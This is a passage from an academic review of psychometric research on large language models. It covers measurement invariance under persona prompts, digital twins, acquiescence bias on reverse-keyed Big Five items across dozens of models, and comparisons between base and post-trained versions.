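A permutation test replaces the fixed threshold with a baseline for each questionnaire and model. The audit shuffles the item labels on the model's loadings 500 times, which keeps the sizes of the loadings but breaks their match to the items, and recalculates φ against the human factors each time. If k of the shuffled values equal or exceed the real one, the p-value is (k + 1) / 501, so the result is significant at the .05 level when k is at most 24.

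| Questionnaire | Mean φ with humans | Mean φ by chance | Models above chance, of those with a factor solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work performance (18 items) | .828 | .365 | 30 of 30 |
| Work engagement (17 items) | .859 | .764 | 27 of 37 |
| Attitudes toward change (18 items) | .770 | .730 | 16 of 35 |
| Engagement with change (15 items) | .802 | .708 | 20 of 35 |

By the usual threshold for φ, work engagement passes and work performance narrowly fails. Compared with the chance baseline, however, the models do better on work performance (.46 above chance) than on work engagement (less than .10 above). Ten models did not beat chance on work engagement, including one with a φ of .856. The general-factor example suggests that this is because φ can detect little when all the items correlate with each other. In the human sample, the 17 engagement items are very closely related (an alpha of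 .93), while the work performance questionnaire covers both doing one's job well and counterproductive behaviour and has an alpha of only .72.

This weakens any study that reports φ alone, especially on questionnaires with one dominant factor. Even a significant result is not strong, because beating shuffled labels shows only that the model's loadings bear some relation to the right items, which is a much weaker finding than equal loadings. The audit also tried an invariance check based on the change in CFI but dropped it because the confirmatory models did not converge reliably.

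Every φ in the table compares a model with humans. Two models can each resemble humans but resemble each other less, because they may deviate from humans in different directions. Since φ is a cosine, if two models' factors each have φ = a with the human factor, their φ with each other can be as low as 2a² − 1. This lower limit is .38 for a = .83. Even for a = .95, the threshold for equivalent factors, it is .81, which is too low to count as similar. Real models probably lie well above these limits because they tend to err in the same direction, but comparisons with humans alone can't establish that.

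There is some evidence that models share a tendency to answer different scales too similarly. In the human data, a third of the pairs of subscales within a questionnaire are too closely related to count as distinct by a common criterion. The average among the 37 models is 67%, and only Qwen 3.5 397B matches the human rate. The correlations between Big Five traits in *Limited Ability of LLMs* were also too high under PersonaChat personas, and Claude and Gemini merged three of the learning scales. Models seem to turn a description into a broadly favourable or unfavourable character and answer accordingly. The audit similarly hypothesises that a detailed persona collapses into a single direction such as "hardworking". All its factor results come from prompts with every item in one call, so it could not test whether asking about each scale separately would keep the scales distinct.

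### Digital twins and a test of invariance

Research on digital twins has produced a more favourable result. A digital twin is a model that receives detailed information about one real person, often their earlier survey answers, and responds to new questions as that person. In *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins*, Zhang and Ma (2026) had four recent models answer two Big Five inventories as digital twins: Google's Gemma-4-31B-it, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, DeepSeek V4-Flash and Qwen 3.5 Plus. The prompts ranged from demographics only, through responses to experimental tasks and a selection of features associated with the Big Five, to the full set of features. The richer prompts therefore included trait-relevant information, and Zhang and Ma describe the resulting scores as estimates from proxy information.

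Unlike the other studies, this one ran formal invariance tests. The tests use network models, in which each item is a node and the links represent how strongly items are associated. An algorithm sorts the nodes into communities of closely linked items. Configural invariance holds if the items form the same communities in both groups. An item's network loading measures how much it contributes to its community, and metric invariance holds if these loadings are equal in both groups. The method has no counterpart to an intercept, so it can't test scalar invariance.

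With every kind of prompt, Gemma's answers to the first inventory formed the same Big Five communities as the human answers. Gpt-oss-120b matched the human grouping in four prompt conditions, DeepSeek in three and Qwen in one. Most of the remaining cases counted as partially invariant, meaning the grouping held after some items were removed. But when Qwen was prompted with only the task responses, all the agreeableness items dropped out.

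On this inventory, metric invariance with humans failed for every model and every prompt. More than half the items had significantly different loadings, which were often larger in the twins. On the second inventory, the items grouped less cleanly, and even the human answers didn't form clean Big Five communities. But fewer than half the items differed in loading, and Zhang and Ma classify all the comparisons as partially metric invariant. The two steps are not independent, because when the first step removes items that behave differently, the loadings of the remaining items are more likely to match. The result then applies only to the shortened scale.

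Zhang and Ma also compared the models with one another, which almost no other study in this literature does. On the first inventory, the models' groupings became more alike as the prompts became richer. On the second, they could estimate a common network for the models, but its communities mixed items from different traits. Two models may therefore produce similar structures when given the same detailed description, but different ones when the prompt leaves most of the person unspecified. These results are evidence for configural invariance between some pairs of models under some prompts.

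One correction that Zhang and Ma tried was a constant adjustment for each item, estimated from a small human sample. It removed most of the difference in average trait scores between the twins and the people they portray. A human and their twin are supposed to have the same personality, so a constant gap on particular items looks like unequal intercepts. It could also mean that the model portrays everyone as somewhat more agreeable or calm than they are. The adjustment did little to improve the correlation between a person's answers and the twin's answers to the same items.

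*In Silico Development of Psychometric Scales*, discussed earlier, ran the complete sequence of invariance tests, from configural through scalar to strict, on answers from a language model. It compared simulated men with simulated women rather than one model with another. The study shows that persona data can be orderly enough for a multi-group CFA, so the same analysis with a different model in each group is feasible.

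### Why the results disagree

The 2023 result with missing blocks in Llama 2 and the 2026 result with five clean communities in Gemma came from different models, personas, questionnaires and methods of analysis. No study varies all four, but several vary one or two.

Newer models tend to do better. GPT-4 fitted better than GPT-3.5 in Sühr and colleagues' data, and its loadings were closer to the human ones in *Limited Ability of LLMs*. Wang and colleagues (2024), as summarised by Vogelsmeier and colleagues, gave the BFI-2 and a longer HEXACO inventory to GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 3, and found that newer and larger models were closer to humans. But recency is not sufficient. In the audit of 37 models, all from late 2024 or after, more than half of those with a factor solution did not beat chance on attitudes toward change. GPT-5.4-mini had no valid factor solution on three of the four questionnaires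 and did not beat chance on the fourth.

The personas matter at least as much. With the same items and model version, GPT-4 produced near-human loadings when given PersonaChat characters but an unusable covariance matrix when given demographic descriptions. *Limited Ability of LLMs* sensibly explains this by noting that demographic facts are only weakly related to personality, whereas hobbies and habits give some indication of how a person behaves. De Winter and colleagues had GPT-4 write 2,000 personas itself, and according to Vogelsmeier and colleagues' summary, a clear Big Five structure emerged on a ten-item inventory. Gemma, however, grouped the items correctly with demographics alone. Either it infers more from thin descriptions than GPT-4 did, or it has a stronger template for which answers go together and applies it regardless of the prompt. Zhang and Ma found that twins with only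 demographic information predicted people's actual answers less well, which fits the second explanation because a template would produce correct grouping alongside poorer prediction.

Such a template could come from the training data, where Big Five items and their scoring keys are common. The audit tested whether models had memorised its own questionnaires. They reproduced at most 4.7% of the items word for word, and how much they reproduced was unrelated to how closely their answers resembled human ones. This suggests that memorisation wasn't a serious problem for those Lithuanian translations, but it is weak evidence about the Big Five. A model could also learn that talkative people are usually called outgoing without memorising an inventory.

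The results also depend heavily on the questionnaire. The audit used the same models, people and prompts throughout, but the margin over chance ranged from .04 for attitudes toward change to .46 for work performance. A claim that persona-prompted models do or don't reproduce the factors found in human responses is therefore incomplete without the name of the questionnaire.

The early failures may be partly due to how researchers collected the answers. Sühr and colleagues limited the GPT models to a single token, the unit of text that a model produces at each step, and scored any invalid answer as 3, the midpoint. *Limited Ability of LLMs* allowed longer replies and took the first digit in them, after finding that replies beginning with a digit were overwhelmingly 3s. Many identical midpoint answers shrink the covariances that factor analysis depends on. The two studies used different versions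 of the models, so this can be at most a partial explanation.

Finally, the studies used tests of different difficulty. Sorting 60 items into the right five groups is much easier than reproducing all their correlations, which CFI measures. Gemma passed the easier test but then failed the test of equal loadings. If the earlier studies had used network analysis, GPT-4 might have looked somewhat better, and a confirmatory analysis of Gemma's answers might show a worse fit than its clear communities suggest. The results therefore conflict less than they first seem to. Recent models can often reproduce which items belong together, but there is little evidence that they reproduce the loadings.

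### The model or its picture of people

Full invariance between two persona-prompted models would make their portrayals of people comparable, but it would not show that the factors also describe the models. Much of the evidence suggests that the factors describe the people in the prompts. When Sühr and colleagues removed the personas, the GPT models gave the same answer to most items every time, at all three temperatures tested, which left nothing to analyse. To create some variation, they fixed the answer to the first item at each of the five options in turn and let the model continue from there. GPT-4's CFI for the five-factor structure was then .33, compared with .58 when it had personas and could also see its earlier answers, so most of what structure there was came from the persona descriptions.

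The audit shows the same dependence in more detail by changing one line of a profile at a time and having each model answer again. Switching the role between employee and manager moved the scale scores by an average of .49 human standard deviations, close to the real difference between managers and other staff (.46). Changing education moved them by .33, and changing gender by only .06. Role had a larger effect than education in 34 of the 37 models, and both had a larger effect than gender in all 37. Models from many developers thus associate a person's position with their attitudes in similar ways. A factor that emerges from such answers summarises those associations, and two models could share it while behaving very differently without a persona.

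The default answers of GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 did not behave like those of any consistent character, so factors found across personas would have misdescribed them. A character with a definite level of extraversion should get about the same score from forward-keyed and recoded reverse-keyed items, but when these models answered without personas, the two scores differed by 1.5 points on a five-point scale. This result counts against the plausible objection that a model's picture of people is also a property of the model, and that a post-trained model's ordinary manner may be one more character from that picture, a helpful assistant. If that were so, the persona factors would also describe the assistant, and its answers without a persona would show its position on them.

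Those models date from 2023, and GPT-4 already came much closer to consistency. For current models, a researcher could estimate the factors from several hundred personas and check whether the model's answers without a persona follow the same loadings and intercepts. If they did, persona data would be relevant to comparing the models themselves.

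## Big Five inventories answered by 56 and by 244 models

When a model is given a persona, its answers mostly describe that persona. To measure the models themselves, researchers can leave out the persona, give many models the same questionnaire and treat each model as one respondent.

Meyer and colleagues gave the IPIP-NEO-300, a Big Five inventory with 60 items per trait, to 56 post-trained models. Forty-six were open-weight models, which anyone can download, with 1 to 70 billion parameters. The other ten were proprietary models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Alibaba and xAI. The researchers presented each item in its original wording in a new conversation and set the temperature to zero, so chance played almost no part in the answers. For comparison, they used an archive of answers from 20,993 people.

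The inventory suits the purpose because 40% to 60% of the items for each trait are reverse-keyed. Neuroticism, for example, has 33 forward-keyed items such as "I worry about things" and 27 reverse-keyed ones such as "I keep my cool".

### Separating trait from bias

Two models' answers can differ because the models differ in the trait or because they differ in response bias, a tendency to answer toward one end of the scale, or with one labelled option, whatever the item says. Meyer and colleagues put both into one equation:

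xᵢⱼ = m + kⱼ(θᵢ − m) + bᵢ + εᵢⱼ

Here xᵢⱼ is respondent i's answer to item j, m is the midpoint of the scale (3 on a five-point scale), θ is the respondent's trait level, b is the response bias, and ε is noise. The keying k is +1 for forward-keyed items and −1 for reverse-keyed items, so the trait moves answers to the two kinds of item in opposite directions, while the bias moves them in the same direction.

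Take a model with θ = 4 and b = .5. Its expected answer is 3 + 1 + .5 = 4.5 on forward-keyed items and 3 − 1 + .5 = 2.5 on reverse-keyed items. Half the difference between these answers is 1, which is the distance of the trait from the midpoint. Their average is 3.5, which exceeds the midpoint by exactly the bias. If F is a respondent's mean answer to the forward-keyed items and R the mean answer to the reverse-keyed items, the estimates are therefore

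θ̂ = m + (F − R) / 2

b̂ = (F + R) / 2 − m

The same equation yields a test of what drives the differences between respondents. Leaving out the noise, F = θ + b and R = 2m − θ + b. The constant 2m has no effect on a covariance, so across respondents

Cov(F, R) = Cov(θ + b, −θ + b)

= −Var(θ) + Cov(θ, b) − Cov(b, θ) + Var(b)

= Var(b) − Var(θ)

The two middle terms cancel. If respondents differ mainly in the trait, those who agree more with the forward-keyed items agree less with the reverse-keyed ones, and the covariance is negative. If they differ mainly in bias, the covariance is positive.

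If trait and bias are unrelated across respondents, F and R both have a variance of Var(θ) + Var(b). Their correlation ρ (rho) is then (Var(b) − Var(θ)) / (Var(b) + Var(θ)), and rearranging gives the share of this variance that comes from bias:

bias share = Var(b) / (Var(θ) + Var(b)) = (1 + ρ) / 2

A correlation of −1 means that respondents differ only in the trait, and +1 means that they differ only in bias.

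### Correlations in 56 models and 20,993 people

| Trait | All 56 models | 51 models that varied their answers | Humans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | +.73 | +.63 | −.73 |
| Conscientiousness | +.64 | +.57 | −.74 |
| Extraversion | +.81 | +.74 | −.75 |
| Agreeableness | +.61 | +.55 | −.69 |
| Neuroticism | +.68 | +.59 | −.82 |

For every trait, the correlation between forward-keyed and reverse-keyed averages is strongly positive across models and strongly negative across people. The bias shares are 81–90% for models and 9–16% for people. Five models, including Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct and the 30-billion-parameter TildeOpen, gave the same answer to all 300 items. Excluding them lowers the model correlations, but all remain positive, and the formula then gives bias shares of about 78–87%.

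Negation does not explain this either. Many reverse-keyed items contain a negation, and language models handle negated sentences unreliably, but the correlations changed by at most .08 when Meyer and colleagues dropped those items.

Models from the same developer are not independent respondents, so the published confidence intervals are probably too narrow. But even if the 56 models carried only as much information as 20 independent ones, the 95% interval for the lowest correlation, +.61, would still be above zero, from about .23 to .83.

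### Bias as a difference in intercepts

Researchers score a reverse-keyed item by flipping the answer around the midpoint, so that a 2 becomes a 4. The flipped average is 2m − R = θ − b. If a proportion p of a scale's items are reverse-keyed, the scored trait is

T = (1 − p)(θ + b) + p(θ − b) = θ + (1 − 2p)b

A bias of .5 thus raises the score by .5 on a scale with only forward-keyed items and by .25 when a quarter of the items are reverse-keyed. It has no effect on a balanced scale and lowers the score by .5 when every item is reverse-keyed. Two models with the same trait level and biases of +.5 and −.5 would score one point apart on an all-forward scale, and one point apart in the opposite direction on an all-reverse scale.

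Meyer and colleagues scored each model twice on 14 scales and tasks, once from the forward-keyed items and once from the reverse-keyed items. Their index of average absolute bias was .09 for the average human and ranged from .15 to .99 across the models, with averages of .23 for proprietary models and .48 for open-weight ones. Even Claude Opus's and GPT-5.4's profiles changed substantially with the choice of items, so building a short scale from a longer inventory can unintentionally change a model's apparent personality.

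In the factor model, the construct is ξ = θ − m, the loading is k, and the intercept is m + b. If large models have an average bias of 0 and small models an average bias of .3, a large and a small model at the same trait level will typically differ by .3 on every item, so scalar invariance between the two groups fails. Aichholzer (2014), in *Random intercept EFA of personality scales*, likewise describes agreement bias among people as an intercept that varies from person to person and as a case of differential item functioning.

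An invariance test would miss the failure if all items are forward-keyed, because the shift of .3 is then proportional to the loadings and the scalar model still fits. The scalar model fits worse on a balanced scale, with equal numbers of forward- and reverse-keyed items, because the shift is no longer proportional to the loadings.

Bias also varies within each group, which changes the covariances by adding a second factor on which every item has a loading of +1. On an all-forward scale, this factor has the same loadings as the trait, so the two can't be separated. On a balanced scale the loadings differ, and a one-factor model fits badly. *Does Acquiescence Disagree with Measurement Invariance Testing? (2023)* confirmed this with simulated respondents in two groups, only one of which had an agreement bias. When the bias was large, balanced scales failed at the configural level, and adding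 a bias factor to the model for both groups solved the problem. On unbalanced scales, ignoring the bias did not affect the invariance tests, so the tests don't detect the bias on the scales where it distorts scores most.

Among people, acquiescence bias is often too small to affect invariance tests. Aichholzer (2015), in *Controlling acquiescence bias in measurement invariance tests*, compared education groups on two balanced ten-item inventories, one given to Germans and one to Americans, and found that controlling for the bias hardly changed the conclusions about invariance. In the German survey used in Aichholzer's 2014 paper, the varying intercept explained only 2.8% of the variance in answers to one Big Five inventory and 7.5% in another. Results for language models with biases like those in the panel of 56 would probably be closer to those of the large-bias simulation. If so, a multi-group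 analysis of small and large models on a balanced inventory would fail at its first step unless it included a bias factor.

Balanced keying does not remove the need for a bias factor. In *A validation of the Japanese adaptation of the Big Five Inventory-2*, every scale is balanced, but the models of the individual items fitted adequately only with a bias factor. Balancing cancels the bias in a scale's score only if the bias affects forward-keyed and reverse-keyed items equally, which *Measuring single constructs by single items* calls improbable. If the bias raises forward-keyed answers by .5 and reverse-keyed answers by .3, a balanced score is .1 too high.

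Some models in the panel lean toward agreement and others toward disagreement, so no single correction fits all of them. Two model families can also have the same average bias, with scalar invariance holding between them, while individual models within each family lie far above and below that average. Comparing the two family means would then be sound, but comparing one model from each family on a scale with only forward-keyed items could be badly wrong.

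### Reverse keying and internal consistency

Researchers who report that a model's personality scores are reliable usually rely on internal consistency, meaning how strongly the items of a scale correlate once the reverse-keyed ones are flipped. The equation predicts that bias will inflate this figure on scales with few reverse-keyed items. Two items with the same keying have a covariance of Var(θ) + Var(b). For two items with opposite keying, the covariance after flipping is Var(θ) − Var(b). Averaged over all pairs in a long scale, this comes to

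Var(θ) + (1 − 2p)² Var(b)

If the trait variance is .15, the bias variance .85 and the noise variance .64, the average correlation between items is 1 / 1.64 = .61 on an all-forward scale and .15 / 1.64 = .09 on a balanced one. If we swap the trait and bias variances, so that respondents differ mainly in the trait, the average correlation is still .61 on the all-forward scale but only drops to .52 on the balanced one.

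Meyer and colleagues tested this on the five personality scales and 24 measures of risk preference, some of which are questionnaires and others choices between gambles. For the gambles, keying refers to whether the riskier option is labelled A or B. This matters because a model that always picks B would look risk-seeking if B were always the riskier option.

Across the 29 measures, the proportion of reverse-keyed items correlated at −.95 with the average correlation between items in the models' answers, compared with −.41 in people's answers. On measures with no or almost no reverse-keyed items, the models' average inter-item correlation was .61 and Cronbach's alpha ranged from .85 to .96, which most psychologists would accept as evidence of a coherent trait. On balanced measures, the models' average correlation was close to zero and alpha fell as low as −.52 on one task, while people's answers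 remained consistent.

The result doesn't depend much on how the researchers collected the answers. They tried ten procedures, which varied whether the model saw the preceding items, whether they read its answer from the text or from its probabilities for each option, and the order of the options. The correlation stayed between −.83 and −.95. One weakness is that the measures differ in more than keying. In one gambling task, the keying coincides with whether the gambles involve gains or losses, so a model that treats gains and losses differently would look biased there. Such confounds seem unlikely to explain a correlation this strong across 29 measures, especially since the near-balanced personality scales show the same problem.

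High internal consistency on a scale with only forward-keyed items is therefore not evidence that language models have the trait, or that the scale measures the same thing in two different models, because the bias alone would produce it.

### Model size and access

Larger models were slightly less biased, but not significantly so for any of the five traits. Across the 46 open-weight models, the correlation between absolute bias and the logarithm of the parameter count ranged from −.14 to −.25. With 46 models, a correlation must reach about ±.29 to be significant at the .05 level, and a true correlation of −.25 would do so only about 40% of the time. The results are compatible with a modest benefit of size, but they are evidence against response bias being a problem only in very small models, as is the TildeOpen model that gave one answer throughout. The relationship between reverse keying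 and consistency was also about equally strong in models above and below 7.5 billion parameters.

The ten proprietary models were less biased than the open-weight ones, and the difference was significant for agreeableness (p = .007) and neuroticism (p = .028). Their typical bias equalled the human median on agreeableness and conscientiousness and was about twice the human median on openness and extraversion. This comparison slightly favours the models, because noise in each person's answers inflates the human figure.

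Meyer and colleagues also compared the models with the average human, and all groups of models were more biased. That comparison is too strict, because averaging over thousands of people cancels their noise along with the real biases of those who lean toward agreement and those who lean toward disagreement. The better proprietary models are probably a little more biased than a typical person on some traits, which is between the results of the two comparisons. Size and access are also rough measures of capability, and proprietary models differ from the others in training as well as in scale.

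### Whether a high bias share means that models do not differ

Meyer and colleagues conclude that the apparent profiles are artifacts of the instrument rather than properties of the models. The bias share alone can't establish this, because it also rises when trait variance falls. If the trait variance among people is .35 and the bias variance is .05, their bias share is 12.5%. Models with the same bias variance but a trait variance of only .01 would have a bias share of 83%, even though they would be no more biased than people and would only differ much less in the trait.

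Both causes seem to contribute in the panel, since the models vary more than people in bias and less in the estimated trait. Among the proprietary models, small trait differences may be the main cause. These models' typical bias is close to the human level on two traits, yet their forward-keyed and reverse-keyed averages still correlate positively rather than negatively. With ten models, this evidence is only suggestive.

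Models can differ little in the estimated trait and still have different personalities. The equation fixes every loading at +1 or −1, so it cannot account for a model whose answers depend only weakly on an item's content. Without bias, a model with a true trait level of 4.5 but loadings a fifth of the usual size would answer 3.3 on forward-keyed items and 2.7 on reverse-keyed ones. Its estimated trait would be 3.3, so a failure of metric invariance could be mistaken for a moderate personality. In the extreme case, a model that always gives the same answer has loadings of zero and an estimated trait at the midpoint.

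This account is plausible because the models' estimates cluster near the midpoint on all five traits, as weak loadings would predict. If post-training had simply made all the models similarly agreeable, their agreeableness estimates should cluster well above the midpoint. The study cannot confirm or rule out this account, because each model supplied only one set of answers, which is too few to estimate that model's loadings. It also did not test configural, metric or scalar invariance between groups of models.

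Models can also differ in ways that a trait score does not capture. Kriegmair and Wulff (2026), in *Machine individuality*, had ten post-trained open-weight models rate over 100,000 words on 14 scales, such as how concrete or how arousing a word is, with five repetitions. They divided the variance of the ratings into four parts: differences between words that are shared across models, a constant shift for each model, each model's deviations on particular words, and noise. The constant shift corresponds to the bias b. The word-specific deviations accounted for 16.9% of the variance on average, ranging from 4.8% for how pleasant a word is to 34.0% for whether it seems masculine or feminine.

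A model's deviations on one scale were easier to predict from its own deviations on the other 13 than from those of other models. So models can differ consistently in how they respond to content, even after a researcher removes their general habits of using the scale. However, word ratings don't measure personality, and Kriegmair and Wulff leave open whether the differences predict any other behaviour.

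Kriegmair and Wulff's finding also makes scores harder to compare. If the words were items on a questionnaire, a reaction specific to one model and one item, beyond that model's general level, would count as differential item functioning. In an invariance test, what they call individuality would therefore be a fault in the scale. Averaging the items removes most of it, and the rest shifts the score in a way that depends on which items the scale includes.

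### 244 models from 49 families

The items themselves may also cause problems. Statements such as "I like to go to parties" presuppose a body and a social life, and a model may have no stable way of answering them. Meyer and colleagues acknowledge this but kept the human wording. In *Personality Without Persons?*, Zierahn, Cachero and colleagues (2026) first examined the content validity of five candidate inventories, meaning how well the items represent the trait for the respondents. The original items did not have sufficient content validity for language models, but items adapted for them could reach it. The researchers then gave the best inventory to 244 models from 49 families.

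Differences between models accounted for only 3% of the total variance in scores. This is evidence against the idea that the models had personalities hidden only by unsuitable wording. Models may still have stable traits of some other kind, since the adapted items still target the human Big Five. Other research has started from questionnaires written for language models.

The 3% and the bias share of 81–90% are compatible because they have different denominators. Zierahn and colleagues report the differences between models as a share of all the variance in the scores, while Meyer and colleagues report bias as a share of the differences between models. If both figures held for the same data, models would differ little, and mostly in bias. Even with a figure of 3%, averaging about 130 scores per model would distinguish the models with a reliability of .80 if the other 97% were independent noise.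 But if the rest came from something systematic, such as bias, more data would not help.

The five-factor structure did not appear either. Four of the five traits merged into one, with correlations of at least .92, so reporting five separate scores suggests distinctions that the data do not contain. This is evidence against configural invariance between models and humans. It does not show whether the merged structure is the same in every family, and therefore whether loadings and intercepts are equal across families. The 244 models come from 49 families, an average of about five per family, which is far too few for a separate factor analysis of each. Comparing broader groups, such as small and large models, would be more realistic, but models from the same family would still not be independent. If the correlation within families were .5, the 244 models would provide only about as much information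 as 80 independent ones.

Response bias could explain part of the merging. Two all-forward scales share the same bias, so if their traits are unrelated and the answers contain no noise, their scores will correlate at a value equal to the bias share. A bias share of 85% would give a correlation of .85, which is still below .92. On balanced scales, equal bias on forward and reversed items would cancel. Unless the bias was stronger than in the panel of 56, something else must be raising the correlations between traits.

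Social desirability is an obvious candidate. Zierahn and colleagues compared base models with their instruction-tuned versions and found that instruction tuning systematically shifted scores toward socially desirable traits. A general readiness to agree explains this shift poorly, because on forward-keyed items it would raise neuroticism, which is undesirable, as well as agreeableness. Desirability therefore belongs to θ, not b, in Meyer and colleagues' equation. Their panel had no base models, so it can't show whether the bias itself comes from pretraining or post-training. They doubt that post-training is responsible, since a trained habit of pleasing users should push all models in one direction. But developers use different post-training methods, which could push models in different directions.

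If such a shift raises two unrelated traits, they will correlate in a study that pools base and post-trained models, because one group scores higher on both. This effect alone is unlikely to explain a correlation of .92, because the means of two equally large groups would have to lie almost seven within-group standard deviations apart on each trait. The models probably also differ within each group in how strongly they prefer the desirable answer, whichever trait an item is supposed to measure.

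If agreeableness is not distinct from three other traits in these models, higher scores on all four are better evidence that the models shifted generally toward desirable answers than that four separate traits changed.

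## Base and post-trained versions of the same model, at several sizes

A base model and its post-trained version share their architecture, size and pretraining data. If a questionnaire works differently in the two, post-training is the obvious cause, whereas a difference between models from different developers has more possible causes. But base models often don't answer questionnaires. They are trained to continue text, and a natural continuation of "I worry about things" may be another questionnaire item or the rest of a blog post. Researchers have to get the answer in some other way, and their method may suit one version better than the other.

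### Getting an answer from a base model

The usual solution is to read the model's probabilities instead of its text. A model assigns a probability to every possible next token before producing one. The researcher ends the prompt with "Answer:", looks up the probabilities of the digits 1 to 5, and records either the most probable digit or the probability-weighted average of all five. Hsu, Chou and Chen (2026), in *Tracing Psychometric Inference in Large Language Models*, leave a space after the colon because the software that splits text into tokens might otherwise merge the colon with the digit and invalidate the scoring.

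The most probable digit and the weighted average can lead to different conclusions. Suppose a base model gives the digits 1 to 5 probabilities of .10, .15, .20, .30 and .25, while its post-trained version gives .90 to the digit 4 and .05 each to 3 and 5. The most probable digit is 4 for both, but the weighted averages are 3.45 and 4.00, a gap of .55.

The factor model shows what kind of gap this is. Suppose that a base model answers from the content of the item only part of the time and otherwise spreads its probability evenly over the scale, with a midpoint of m. If w is the weight of this uninformed part, the expected answer is

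(1 − w)(τ + λξ) + wm = [(1 − w)τ + wm] + (1 − w)λξ

In the base model, the loading shrinks from λ to (1 − w)λ and the intercept moves toward the midpoint. With w = .5, if the post-trained model averages 4.2 on agreeableness and 1.8 on neuroticism, the base model would average 3.6 and 2.4. Post-training would seem to have made the model kinder and calmer, although the trait levels are the same and only the loadings and intercepts differ. Reverse-keyed items don't correct for this, because shrinkage pulls their answers toward the midpoint as well.

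When the answer options are words, the choice of scoring rule can also affect the result. *Consistency Without Alignment* (Huynh, 2026) used a signalling game in which a model is given two hidden objects and picks the phrase from a fixed list that best hints at them. Longer phrases have lower total probabilities, so Huynh applied three rules: the total log-probability, the average log-probability per token, and the total minus the phrase's log-probability when the prompt leaves out the objects. The rules selected the same phrase only about 60% of the time. The table shows how much more often each model chose the same phrase for an item after the options were reordered than its general preferences would produce.

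| Qwen3 model | Total minus neutral prompt | Total | Average per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7B, base | .097 | .133 | .024 |
| 1.7B, post-trained | .080 | .059 | .094 |
| 8B, base | .154 | .216 | .182 |
| 8B, post-trained | .260 | .143 | .221 |

At both sizes, which version responds more to the items depends on the rule. With 125 items, some of these differences may be due to chance, but a study that reported only one column could have concluded that either version responds more. Using digits avoids the problem of length, though a model can still favour one digit regardless of the question.

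The alternative is to give the base model a chat template, the set of markers that post-trained models use to separate the user's message from their own reply. Huynh scored each base model with the template of its post-trained sibling and argued that unfamiliarity with the template could explain why a base model responds less to the items, but not why it responds as much or more.

The argument works for measures of responsiveness and consistency, because an unfamiliar format should only lower them. It doesn't apply to trait scores, because an unfamiliar format could push agreeableness up or down. It also reverses when researchers give both versions plain text without a template, as Hsu and colleagues did. The post-trained model is then the one in an unfamiliar format, so a poor result is ambiguous for that model instead of the base model.

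In *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior*, Song, Choi and colleagues (2025) compared the base and post-trained versions of Qwen2.5-7B, Gemma3-4B, Gemma3-27B and Qwen3-30B-A3B on the 40-item Portrait Values Questionnaire (PVQ-40), which covers ten values such as benevolence and power. They gave both versions the same plain prompts and averaged the probabilities of the numbered options across two opposite orders. The post-trained versions had also written out their answers in another part of the study. The value rankings from option probabilities and from written answers correlated at .98 and .88 in the Gemma models, but at only .74 in Qwen2.5-7B and .54 in Qwen3-30B. In the two Qwen pairs, the change of method altered the ranking more than post-training did, as the base and post-trained rankings correlated at .87 and .85.

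### Three claims about a change in scores

When a base model and its post-trained version score differently, researchers may conclude that the trait level, the score's reliability, or the score's meaning changed. The factor model represents these changes with different quantities.

| Claim | What changes in the factor model | Evidence that supports it |
|---|---|---|
| The trait level changed | The mean α | Scores differ on items with equal loadings and intercepts |
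| The reliability changed | The share of score variance due to the construct | Repeated or parallel measurements agree more closely, or less |
| The meaning changed | Loadings, intercepts, or the items tied to a factor | Answers differ between versions that have the same trait level |

The claims are easy to confuse because one result often fits several of them. For example, the shrunken answers in the calculation above look like a change in level but come from a change in loadings and intercepts.

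Reliability is easy to confuse with stability, but post-training can increase stability while reducing reliability. A model's score is stable if it barely changes when the researcher repeats the test. Scores are reliable, in the sense that matters for comparing models, if most of their variance comes from real differences between models. Suppose the variance between base models is .30 and the noise variance is .20, so reliability is .30 / .50 = .60. If post-training cuts the noise variance to .08 but also makes the models more alike, reducing the variance between them to .05, reliability falls to .05 / .13 = .38 and the questionnaire becomes worse at telling the models apart.

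### Trait levels after post-training and in larger models

Several studies have found that post-trained models describe themselves more favourably than base models do. Zierahn and colleagues found a shift toward socially desirable traits after instruction tuning (see the previous section). *The Personality Illusion* (Han, Kocielnik and colleagues, 2025) had earlier found a similar shift in six pairs of Llama, Qwen, Mistral and OLMo models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters. Each model answered the Big Five Inventory and a self-regulation questionnaire 27 times, with three runs for each combination of three system prompts and three temperatures.

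Han and colleagues then used the six trait scores to predict whether a set of answers came from a base or a post-trained model. Higher openness, higher agreeableness and lower neuroticism predicted a post-trained model, while extraversion and conscientiousness made no significant difference. The coefficient for openness was 1.48, which means that one extra standard deviation of openness multiplies the odds of a post-trained model by about 4.4 when the other traits are equal. Han and colleagues describe the post-trained models as about 1.5 standard deviations more open, but the regression does not show this, because the coefficient gives little information about the difference in average openness between the two groups.

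In Song and colleagues' four pairs of base and post-trained models, scores for benevolence, universalism (concern for all people and for nature) and agreeableness rose in 11 of 12 comparisons, by an average of .88 points. The rises were very uneven, with benevolence going up by 2.22 points in Gemma3-4B but hardly at all in Qwen2.5-7B.

The jump in Gemma3-4B may reflect how the base version answered the items more than what it valued. The scale runs from 1 to 6, so a model whose score rises by 2.22 can't have started above 3.78, which is close to the midpoint of 3.5. A model that hardly responds to the items would also score near the midpoint. Song and colleagues also calculated η² (eta squared), the share of the variation between a model's item answers that depends on which value the item measures. η² is 1 if a model gives 5 to both benevolence items and 2 to both power items, and 0 if it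 gives one 5 and one 2 within each pair. If 40 items were assigned to ten values at random, η² would average 9/39, or .23. The base version of Gemma3-4B reached only .19, which fits this reading. Its answers to benevolence items were no more alike than answers to items picked at random, so their average is hard to interpret as a level of benevolence.

The same doubt applies to comparisons by size. Tosato, Helbling and colleagues (2025), in *Persistent Instability in LLM’s Personality Measurements*, tested 25 open-source models, none of them base models, with 1 to 685 billion parameters. They used the 44-item version of the Big Five Inventory (BFI-44) and a questionnaire on Machiavellianism, narcissism and psychopathy. Larger models scored higher on openness, conscientiousness, extraversion and agreeableness, and lower on neuroticism and the three dark traits. Their scores were often outside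 the typical human range.

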